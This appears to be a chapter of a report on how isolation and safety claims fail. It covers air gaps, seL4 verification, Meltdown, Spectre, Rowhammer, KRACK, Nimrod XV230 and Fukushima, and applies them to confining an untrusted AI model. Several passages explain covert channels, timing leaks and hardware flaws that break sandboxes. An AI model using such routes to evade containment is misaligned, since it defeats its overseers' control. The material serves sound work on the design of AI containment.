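ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas says air gaps add protection but are "not a silver bullet" against outdated systems or careless habits. ESET attributed every framework in its review to advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and patient groups that often work for governments. This may be because air gaps keep out most ordinary criminals, or because those criminals have easier ways to make money than attacking isolated networks.

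Langner is much less impressed by air gaps, and sees the emphasis on them after Stuxnet as one sign that people had misunderstood the attack. He also says a copycat would not need a government's resources, because civilian plants use standard equipment and are easier to reach than Natanz. If McGurk's sample was at all typical, many of those plants have no air gap, so his point is partly an argument for building real ones.

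Many plants have a good reason to connect because someone outside needs their readings. A one-way hardware link, or data diode, can supply the readings without opening a path back. In a common design, a single optical fiber runs from a light source on the plant's side to a light sensor on the office side. An attacker who takes over every computer in the office still cannot send a command through that fiber, because the plant's end has nothing that can receive it. This is about as strong as a structural claim gets, since it depends on the hardware and its installation rather than on bug-free software.

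A data diode protects in only one direction. An outward link blocks commands to the plant but would let a spy's stolen files out along with the readings. If the owner reverses it to bring in software updates, secrets stay inside but malware can enter with the updates. Stuxnet needed no return path to do its damage, so an inward link that carried infected project files would have been enough for the attackers. A diode also has no effect on anything that travels by another route. Langner's example of an easy way into a hard target is a contractor who carries an infected laptop past "fifteen firewalls, three data diodes, and an intrusion detection system."

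None of these cases gives the failure rate of real air gaps. A gap that kept attackers out for twenty years rarely makes the news, and it may never have been attacked. Suppose that each of ESET's 17 frameworks got into ten networks. Those 170 networks would be 17 percent of the total if 1,000 air-gapped networks existed, but fewer than one in 500 if there were 100,000. The published record also omits break-ins that nobody noticed, which makes air gaps look more reliable than they are, and several of the frameworks ran for years before anyone exposed them. McGurk's figures partly avoid these problems because the department examined sites whether or not an attack had succeeded there, but they concern whether gaps exist, not whether real ones hold. To measure that, investigators would have to inspect a fixed set of isolated networks, including those with no apparent problems.

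## The seL4 kernel, whose isolation was proved

Formal verification provides evidence that a barrier's track record and red-team tests cannot. Engineers write down exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically that a model of the program always does it, with a computer checking every step. The proof covers every input the model allows, including those nobody would have thought to test. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that it keeps programs apart unless its configuration lets them communicate.

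A kernel has full control of the hardware, so its flaws endanger every program running on it. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and Heiser (2026) estimates in *seL4* that they contain thousands of faults. seL4 is a microkernel of roughly 10,000 lines. It leaves file systems, networking and most device drivers to ordinary programs, which it isolates from one another. To use a piece of memory or a communication channel, a program must hold a capability for it, which is a token that the kernel issues and programs cannot forge.

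### From specification to C code

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C follow an abstract specification, which describes the effect of each request a program can make. The proof uses refinement, a method that matches each step of the code with a step the specification permits. For example, the specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready, and the code picks the ready program with the highest priority, which is one of the permitted choices.

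The general rule starts from a correspondence between states of the code and states of the specification. Suppose state s of the code corresponds to state σ of the specification, and the code moves from s to s′. The specification must then allow a move from σ to some σ′ that corresponds to s′. If this holds for every possible step, and the starting states correspond, then the specification allows everything the kernel does.

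The proof allows user programs to do anything with the memory and requests available to them, so it covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. This is very useful for confining an AI model, because even a far more capable model would find no flaws to exploit in seL4's verified code, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The kernel cannot crash or loop forever, and it cannot have a buffer overflow, which is the usual first step in the attacks on marked memory.

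The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. The finished proof was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or created a security vulnerability.

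### Assumptions behind the proof

Klein and colleagues wrote that verification "can never be absolute" and listed their assumptions. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research institute where most of them worked, listed "secure" among the things the proof did not imply. The proof showed that the code matched the specification, but a specification can itself permit something its writers would not want.

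Later proofs narrowed that gap. *The Proof*, a plain-language account by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, explains that the specification has two security properties. Integrity means a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality means it cannot read or, within limits, infer data without permission. The group finished the confidentiality proof for RISC-V processors in December 2021, and the seL4 Foundation has since announced the same result for 64-bit Arm. By 2026 the proofs for all versions totaled well over a million lines.

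The table gives the main assumptions in *The Proof* and earlier accounts, and their position in 2026.

| Assumption | What it covers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | GCC, a compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines | No longer needed where a separate tool has checked the compiled kernel against the C code |
| The assembly code is correct | About 600 lines that enter and leave the kernel and control the hardware | Still assumed |
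| The boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines that bring the kernel to its first valid state | Still assumed |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Fast copies of memory, and the hardware that decides which memory a program sees | Still assumed |
| The hardware works as specified | Processor and memory chips, with no tampering | Still assumed |
| No device overwrites the kernel | Network cards, disks and other devices that write to memory directly | Extra hardware can restrict which memory a device reaches |
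| Secrets leak only through channels in the model | The model includes information stored in the kernel and leaves out timing | Timing remains outside the proof |

Flaws have been found in parts of the kernel that the proof assumed to be correct. In the notes to version 16, seL4 (2026) disclosed two that affected verified configurations. One let a program crash the kernel on certain 32-bit Arm processors, because the kernel did not check whether a piece of memory was still in use before performing cache maintenance on it. This flaw affected every earlier version. The other was in the switch between programs, and could let one program overwrite another program's value in a processor register.

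So the claim that the kernel can never crash was false for some verified systems, although the theorem was true. An attacker needed unusual privileges to cause the crash, and two standard toolkits for building seL4 systems do not grant them. seL4's developers had named these weak points in advance, which most developers of unverified software cannot do. A third flaw described in the same notes let an attacker run code with the kernel's full privileges, but it affected only unverified configurations.

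The proof also assumes that the kernel is configured correctly. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021) specifies that the kernel controls information flow when it is correctly configured. If a designer gives two programs capabilities for the same page of memory, the kernel will correctly let them share it. The verification also applies only to a single processor core, as Heiser notes, while most modern chips have several.

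### Attacks on a helicopter and a drone

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the kernel in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which began in 2012. One of the program's vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), by several of seL4's developers and their partners, describes how engineers moved the existing Linux software on the helicopter's mission computer into virtual machines, simulated computers that seL4 kept separate. They put the untrusted camera software in its own virtual machine.

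When the program began, hackers could have taken over the helicopter about as easily as they could break into a home Wi-Fi network. In 2015 a red team had six weeks with the helicopter and controlled one part of its computer system from the start. Kevin Hartnett reported in Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) that the team could not break out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation. In 2021 DARPA invited attendees of the hacker conference DEF CON to try to take over a drone that ran seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the system.

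These exercises tested the configuration, the drivers and the assembly code along with the verified C, so they give evidence for some assumptions that the proof does not test. The helicopter exercise is more informative because the attackers started inside the system, as an untrusted AI model would. But it took place in 2015, three years before the processor attacks Meltdown and Spectre became public, so the red team was unlikely to try anything like them. Leaked secrets would also have mattered less than on a shared server, because a helicopter's owner mainly cares about who controls it.

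### Bugs in and around verified software

Compilers allow a nearly controlled comparison between verified and unverified software. Xavier Leroy wrote CompCert, which translates C into machine code, and proved that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested CompCert and ten other compilers for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran each compiled version. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers.

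Some of CompCert's early bugs were in its front end, the part that reads the source code, which Leroy had not yet verified. Another came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, which led CompCert to produce instructions containing numbers too large to fit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them. After Leroy fixed the front end, Csmith ran for about six years of processor time without finding another case in which CompCert silently produced wrong code. It never found errors in CompCert's verified middle stages, though it found them in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested.

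GCC and LLVM are much larger than CompCert and support more features, so comparing raw bug counts exaggerates the benefit of proof. The location of CompCert's bugs is better evidence, because the same tester was run on its verified and unverified parts and found errors only in the unverified ones.

Three verified distributed systems had a similar pattern. Distributed systems run on several computers that must agree on shared data even when messages get lost. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the real network and disk. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. A specification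 can be too weak if, for example, it doesn't say whether the system might carry out the same request twice (lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*).

When the study came up on a mailing list for safety engineers, Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the abstract alone was misleading and quoted a further passage. Fonseca and colleagues had spent more than eight months searching, looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols, and found none. All three systems were research prototypes, so their shim layers were probably tested less than commercial code. The count of 16 bugs is therefore a poor guide to how many a mature product would have, but this doesn't affect the finding about where the bugs were.

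Both studies suggest that a reviewer should test the edges of a verified component hardest. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing those edges that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### A proved Wi-Fi handshake and KRACK

A correct proof can also fail to cover a serious attack. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, the standard introduced in 2004, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides.

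In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, which let a nearby attacker decrypt traffic from many devices without learning the key. The attack exploits how the Wi-Fi standard handles lost messages. After receiving the third handshake message, the phone installs the key and sends the fourth. If the attacker blocks the fourth, the access point sends the third again. The phone then reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter.

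The phone combines the counter with the key to produce a stream of bits, then encrypts each packet by combining it with that stream. If the counter repeats, the phone encrypts two packets, A and B, with the same stream, K. The attacker records the encrypted packets, A ⊕ K and B ⊕ K, where ⊕ is the combining operation. Combining them gives A ⊕ B, because K ⊕ K cancels out. If the attacker can guess A, for instance because it is a standard web request, combining A with A ⊕ B reveals B.

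Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack did not contradict either proved property, since the key stayed secret and both sides were who they claimed to be. The proof's model did not cover when a device installs the key. Users had taken "the handshake is secure" to mean that nobody could read their traffic, which also depends on what the device does with the key afterwards. Manufacturers fixed the problem with software updates that stop a device from resetting the counter for a key already in use.

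### Processors that did not keep programs apart

Nearly all software isolation, verified or not, relies on the processor and memory chips to keep each program's data separate. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers demonstrated three ways this hardware can fail to do so.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson had already asked the underlying question of how a customer could use someone else's program without letting it pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Cutting off the program's files and messages is not enough. If the system refuses to open a file that another program is using, the confined program can open a file to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, and an accomplice can read the signal by trying to open the same file. The program could also vary how heavily it loads the computer, which would measurably slow other programs. Lampson called this last kind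 of route a covert channel.

Lampson thought that a system could in principle close such channels, for example by slowing programs down or adding useless disk activity to hide the real pattern. Because this could be inefficient, he suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might instead limit how much information each channel carries. Similarly, seL4's confidentiality proof rules out signals through information stored in the kernel, such as the state of a lock, but doesn't cover timing channels, which are left to experiment.

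Rowhammer corrupts memory directly. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. If a program reads one row hundreds of thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighboring rows and flip bits that the program never accessed. Kim and colleagues showed this in 2014 in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien, whose proof about a password program assumed that an attacker could flip one bit, used real bit flips to take over a Linux computer. They flipped bits in the tables that the processor uses to determine which memory each program may use. Bit flips can change those tables even if a verified kernel maintains them correctly. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if someone can make the hardware misbehave in this way.

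Meltdown, an attack made public in January 2018, reads the kernel's memory through timing. Modern processors save time by starting later instructions before they have finished earlier ones. A program asks for a byte of kernel memory that it is not allowed to read. Before the processor blocks the request, it starts the next instruction, which uses the forbidden byte to choose one of 256 places in the program's own memory. If the byte is 83, the processor fetches place number 83 into its cache. The processor then blocks the request and discards the results, but the cache keeps its contents. The program times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fast one reveals the byte. In tests, the attack read about half a megabyte a second, fast enough to copy a 32-byte encryption key in well under a millisecond.

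Spectre makes another program leak its own data. Processors predict which way a decision in the code will go and run ahead on that prediction. Suppose a service checks that a requested item number is within its list before looking the item up. An attacker sends many valid numbers, which trains the processor to predict that the check will pass, and then sends a number far outside the list. The processor wrongly predicts a pass and reads whatever memory lies there, possibly a password, before it corrects the error. As with Meltdown, the attacker recovers the value from its effect on the cache.

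Meltdown affected mostly Intel chips, but Spectre affected nearly every fast processor on the market. Processor specifications describe what each instruction computes and deliberately leave out how long it takes, so a proof based on one cannot cover such attacks. To counter Meltdown, seL4's developers added an option on Intel-type processors that hides almost all kernel memory from ordinary programs.

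These flaws also show that separate barriers can fail together. Operating systems, web browsers and cloud providers all relied on the same assumption about processors, and it failed for all of them at once. Putting one sandbox inside another, even if the two were written independently, would have added little protection against a flaw in the chip they both ran on. The same applies to AI sandboxes that share a processor, since they can exchange timing signals.

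Researchers have been working on a remedy called time protection, in which the kernel gives each program its own share of the cache and clears other shared parts of the processor before it switches programs. The proof does not yet cover time protection. Trustworthy Systems lists a June 2026 talk on removing obstacles to verifying it for seL4.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal verification used to be too expensive for all but a handful of small, important programs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented work with the verification company Theorem that lowers that cost. In a few weeks, Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 widely used open-source libraries.

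All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source software on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements to prove. Each statement is that a program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes. Testing could never cover all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

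Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reported that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. No human will read them all, or needs to. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The work also led to fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads structured text, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology news site.

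EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers 239 specific ways into the libraries, in programs that run one task at a time with a fixed amount of memory. This is much narrower than "123 secure libraries". The proofs use a model of Linux and do not rule out bugs other than crashes. OpenNET adds that they leave out multithreading, code that a program loads while it runs, and faulty hardware. A library could therefore pass and still return a wrong answer, or crash when another program calls a function that the tests never used.

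The proofs also concern code compiled for RISC-V, while most servers use x86 or Arm processors. The same source code compiled for x86 is a different program, so the proof does not automatically apply to it. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a proof that covers an x86 program under Linux from start to finish. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind, and acknowledges that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

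Another part of Anthropic's work illustrates the problem of specifications. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the programming language Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The proof could not show that the description matches CPython itself, so the team had to test the new interpreter against CPython by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results matched 99.95 percent of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

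### Which doubts a proof removes

Of the five conditions behind an impossibility claim, a proof best supports the condition that components behave as specified. A reviewer of verified code can almost stop worrying that a clever input will expose a programming error. Trustworthy Systems advises readers who doubt the proof to worry about its assumptions, which are much more likely to cause trouble than an error in the checking. The record supports this advice, since CompCert's wrong-code bugs, the 16 bugs in distributed systems and seL4's recent flaws were all outside the verified parts.

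A proof helps less with the list of paths. It covers every path in its formal model, but KRACK and Meltdown used behavior that such models left out. Verified code should withstand an attacker of any skill who has only the access that the formal model allows, so a reviewer can worry less about how capable an AI is and more about what it can access. Capability still matters somewhat, because a capable AI might discover a new hardware flaw.

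As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the work will be deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has already moved to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells verification, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also wary. Though optimistic about the technique, Keles gains little confidence from hearing that someone has "formally verified" a system, because people use the phrase for many different things. A safety case that uses the phrase should state the exact theorem and its assumptions, and give separate evidence for each assumption.

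When the kernel's code changes, a checker can show that the old proof no longer fits. Repairing the proof took Klein and colleagues less than one person-week after they added a simple new request to the kernel, but about a person-year after a deeper change to less than 5 percent of the code. The checker does not catch configuration changes in the same way. If an engineer gives an isolated program a capability for the network driver, the program can send data out even though every theorem about seL4 remains true.

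## Accidents that safety documents had ruled out: Nimrod XV230 and Fukushima

seL4's developers had a proof and a list of what it assumed. Nobody can prove in this way that an aircraft or a nuclear power station is safe, so engineers rule out many accidents by judgment. They decide that a failure is too unlikely to matter, or that someone would repair it before it did harm. Such judgments preceded the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006 and the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, and in both cases people had information that should have changed their minds. Nuclear regulators now demand a great deal of evidence before they accept that an accident cannot happen. US aviation authorities went further with aircraft fuel tanks, and required a second safeguard in case the claim was wrong.

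### Leaking fuel and a hot pipe

The Nimrod MR2 was a British maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner. On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 refueled from a tanker aircraft over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within another minute, the fire had breached the pressurized hull. The crew turned toward Kandahar and sent a last radio message five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards, the pilot of another aircraft saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died.

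The fire started in a dry bay, a compartment next to one of the fuel tanks. Ducts in the bay carried air from the engines at about 400 degrees Celsius, hot enough to ignite jet fuel without a spark. The Society of Petroleum Engineers explains that fuel escaped during the refueling, ran toward the rear and collected in the bay, where it touched an exposed part of the ducts. The crew had no way to reach the fire. After about five minutes, the fire had boiled the fuel in the neighboring tank, and the tank burst.

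*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the danger to three design changes. Hawker Siddeley fitted the first hot-air duct in about 1969, and its successor, British Aerospace, added another in about 1979 to supply a cooling system. British Aerospace then made the air-to-air refueling equipment permanent in about 1989. Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could recover it, so the source of the fuel remains somewhat uncertain. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely overflowed during refueling, with a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely source, but he had no doubt that the ducts ignited it.

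New regulations in September 2002 required military aircraft to have a safety case. BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third. The safety case listed the danger of fire from the ducts as Hazard H73. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. The Review found that the company deliberately did not disclose at handover meetings in 2004 how much work it had left unfinished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports.

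The ministry's team then had to classify the outstanding hazards, and rated H73 "Tolerable". George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". Army Technology reports Baber's view that a higher grade would have been correct and would have led to further action. Although the safety case never claimed that a fire was impossible, the grade had much the same effect, because it meant that nobody had to examine the bay further.

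A better estimate of how often couplings leaked might not have been enough, because the safety case had also missed the danger from the refueling equipment, which probably supplied the fuel. In the terms used for computer isolation, the list of paths was incomplete, because fuel could reach the ducts without escaping from any pipe near them. The safety case also did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay. Someone who asked what would happen if H73 occurred would have noticed that the crew could do nothing about it.

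### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to read the reports carefully, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. But 30 years of successful flying is weak evidence about the risk of a rare accident. If the fleet had faced a one in a hundred chance of a catastrophic fire each year, it would still have had about a three in four chance of going 30 years without one.

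The record also predated changes to the aircraft and how it was used. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, lists among the causes the aging of the fleet, repeated extensions of its retirement date and much heavier use over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused no alarm, and because no disaster followed, people came to treat leaks as normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The Review called this a missed "wake up call".

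None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base, the people who knew the aircraft best, helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The safety case took four years and cost about £400,000. It described the aircraft as designed, but the danger came partly from how the aircraft had aged and how the crews had come to fly it.

### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

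Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for different evidence than engineers who have to find out how it could kill someone. Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, treats this as an objection to the method itself, and she had been making such criticisms since at least 2011. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her complaints echo those of Haddon-Cave, who wrote that many military safety cases had become self-fulfilling prophecies. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make the system safe.

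Some people who work with safety cases largely agree that they are prone to confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend the method, accept that the risk is credible. But they argue that other criticisms rest on false premises, such as the belief that developers write a safety case only after development ends. That is a fair defense of safety cases in general, but it doesn't apply to the Nimrod's, which was written more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service.

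A second defense of safety cases is that other methods are no better. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin asked why confirmation bias did not also affect the engineers who approve aircraft designs for the US aviation regulator, many of whom work for the manufacturers. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, on the same list, had seen companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and had noticed no systematic bias among assessors who used safety cases. If that experience is typical, abolishing safety cases would not remove the problem. But this is one person's impression, and assessors who share a bias would have trouble noticing it.

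The same contributor did see bias in a rule that lets companies reuse old software because it has been "proven in use", and called the rule's requirements weak. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" also relied on past use as evidence of safety.

The Nimrod case cannot settle the dispute, because no method of assessment works if advisers sign reports they have not read. However, Leveson's objection seems particularly strong against impossibility claims. Supporting such a claim requires someone to search for a path to the outcome it rules out, and a person who already believes that no path exists is likely to stop searching too early.

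Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 still called them "invaluable", but he proposed renaming them "Risk Cases". The writers would then have to show that they had controlled the risks, which is easier to test than a claim that the system is safe. He also wanted the armed forces to write the cases themselves, briefly and in plain language, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The name has not changed, but *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK government's current manual for military air safety cases, contains some of the same ideas. Writers must define the operations and surroundings their claim covers, and the manual gives air-to-air refueling as an example of a capability that may need extra measures. It also notes that orders written to reduce hazards rest on the assumption that someone has identified all the credible ones, and it requires a separate justification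 for that assumption, which the Nimrod safety case did not adequately provide.

The safety-case guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has an appendix on the shortcomings that Haddon-Cave found.

### A blackout that was supposed to be short

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat long after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Most older plants need electricity to remove that heat. A plant normally draws power from the grid and has diesel generators in case the grid fails. If it loses both, it is in a station blackout and must rely on batteries and any cooling equipment that can run without the alternating current (AC) that the grid and generators supply.

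The 1990 design guidelines of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission required a plant to withstand a short loss of all AC power, which regulators and companies customarily took to mean 30 minutes or less. A commentary added that designers need not consider a long loss, because they could expect repairs to the power lines or the emergency generators. The commission was therefore claiming it was impossible for a blackout to last long enough to damage the fuel.

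The argument had some basis, since the Japanese grid was very reliable and a plant had several generators, any one of which could keep the essential equipment going. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recounts that its own rules originally went further, leaving out a simultaneous loss of grid and on-site AC power altogether because people considered it "incredible". Data from operating plants and studies of the likelihood of accidents changed that view. In 1988 the NRC required each plant to be able to withstand a station blackout of a specified duration and recover from it, keeping the core cool and the containment intact throughout.

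Japanese regulators knew about the American change. According to a translation in *Fukushima Management and Government Performance*, an internet forum discussion, a Japanese working group took up the subject in the early 1990s because the United States had begun to regulate blackouts, which American studies had found contributed substantially to the risk of core damage at some plants. The working group left the Japanese guideline as it was. The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the accident reported in 2012 that the regulators had asked the power companies to explain in writing why no change was necessary. This is close to the bias Leveson describes, since the companies had to supply an argument for a conclusion they had been given.

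On March 11, 2011, one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded struck off northeastern Japan and cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant's connections to the grid. The plant's diesel generators started as designed. The tsunami arrived less than an hour later and, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Daiichi* (2013), left the plant without on-site or off-site power. Twelve of the 13 emergency generators stopped supplying electricity. Two of the twelve were not flooded, but the water had ruined the switchboards that connected them to the reactors. The plant did not get grid power back until March 20, by which time three reactors had melted down.

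The tsunami disproved the assumption that one source of power would remain available or that workers could soon restore one. The guideline's reasoning fits ordinary breakdowns, which happen separately and leave the rest of the plant intact. If the grid connection fails once in 100 years, each of two generators has a one in 100 chance of not starting, and these failures are independent, the plant will lose all AC power once in a million years. But if once in a thousand years an earthquake also cuts the power lines and its tsunami floods both generators, the plant will lose all AC power about a thousand times as often, however reliable the generators are. The same flood also slows repairs, because it leaves debris on the roads and seawater in the electrical rooms.

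The accident also went beyond the guideline because the rule covered AC power, but the flood disabled the batteries that ran the instruments and controls at two of the reactors as well. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) notes that operators improvised with car batteries, without a plan or training for doing so. Okamoto (2021), in *Discussion on Station Blackout*, therefore treats a loss of all electricity as a separate event from a loss of AC power, with its own likelihood and countermeasures.

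TEPCO, which owned the plant, had a specific reason to doubt its tsunami defenses. They were designed for a tsunami of about six meters, and the water on March 11 reached about 14 or 15. In 2008, an internal TEPCO calculation that assumed a large earthquake farther along the coast had produced a height of 15.7 meters. Managers considered the scenario too uncertain to act on and sent it for further study. They might reasonably have wanted better evidence before building a huge sea wall, but they had less excuse for leaving so many generators and switchboards in basements, since watertight doors or a few generators on higher ground would have been much cheaper.

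The American rule of 1988 would have helped only partly, because most US plants planned for blackouts of four or eight hours. The NRC reopened its rules in 2012 because of Fukushima and went on to require plants to maintain cooling indefinitely after losing all AC power, first with installed equipment, then with portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally with outside help. This approach doesn't require proof that a blackout will be short, but the plant still has to prove that the portable equipment would survive the disaster and that workers could connect it in time.

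### The IAEA's "practical elimination"

Some nuclear accidents would be too severe for portable pumps to help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that publishes international nuclear safety standards, uses the term "practical elimination" for ruling out these accidents. IAEA's *Assessment of the Safety Approach for Design Extension Conditions* (2023) allows a designer to treat an accident as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible or if the designer can show "with a high level of confidence" that it is extremely unlikely to arise.

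The idea applies only to chains of events that could lead to a large or early release of radioactive material and that designers have no reasonable way to mitigate. A release is early if people nearby would need protection but would probably not get it in time, and large if protective measures limited in duration and area would not be enough. Designers have to provide a way to cope with other accidents, even improbable ones.

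The IAEA prefers a demonstration of physical impossibility, but accepts it only in very specific cases. The designer must show that the laws of nature prevent the event, and may not rely on any active component or operator action. Few of the barriers used for software would meet that standard. A firewall is an active component, and a sandbox depends on a running kernel. A data diode comes much closer, as long as it is the only connection.

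Even a sound physical argument applies only to the space it covers. The steel containment vessels at Fukushima were filled with nitrogen so that hydrogen from overheated fuel would have no oxygen to burn in. No hydrogen exploded inside them, but some escaped into the surrounding reactor buildings, which contained ordinary air, and three of those buildings exploded.

If the event is physically possible, the designer must first list the ways it could happen. The IAEA calls for two searches. One starts from physical phenomena that could breach the containment, such as a steam explosion, and works back to their causes. The other starts from each sequence of failures that could melt the core and works forward to see whether it also threatens the containment. Each search can catch routes that the other misses. Both must cover every building that holds nuclear fuel and every normal operating mode,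 including maintenance, when the containment may be open. The Nimrod's analysts could have found the refueling overflow this way, by asking how fuel might reach a hot duct and, separately, where fuel might go in each stage of a flight.

The designer must then show that there are enough safeguards, with adequate margins, and that they are independent of one another. Equipment that supplies a safeguard with electricity or cooling water must be as reliable as the safeguard, unless the safeguard can work without that supply. If a safeguard needs a person to act, the designer must show that the person would have the information, training, access and time to do so. The last two requirements address weaknesses exposed at Fukushima, where safety equipment depended on switchboards that flooded and staff worked in the dark.

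The IAEA says a designer who has met a numerical target for accident probability must still do the engineering analysis and consider further reasonable improvements. The designer must also add up the probabilities of all the different accident sequences, because twenty that are each acceptably rare may together exceed the target. For earthquakes, floods and similar hazards, records may be too short to show how often an extreme one occurs. The IAEA then recommends adding a margin to the event the plant was designed for and checking what would happen if that larger event struck. The designer can do this without deciding whether the larger event is likely enough to plan for, a question TEPCO's managers could not settle for a 15-meter tsunami.

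The IAEA treats emergency plans and measures for limiting a severe accident's effects as compulsory even when the accident has been "practically eliminated". This makes more sense if the phrase describes the strength of the evidence, which may turn out to be mistaken. If it meant that the accident could not happen, there would be no point in planning for it.

### Components whose failure is called incredible

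The reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel tank that holds the core, is the standard example of a component that must not break. If it burst, the plant would have no way to keep water on the fuel, and fragments might break through the containment. Engineers cannot realistically build a second vessel around it to contain a burst. British engineers have therefore traditionally argued that some components have "incredibility of failure", a term the IAEA treats as related to practical elimination.

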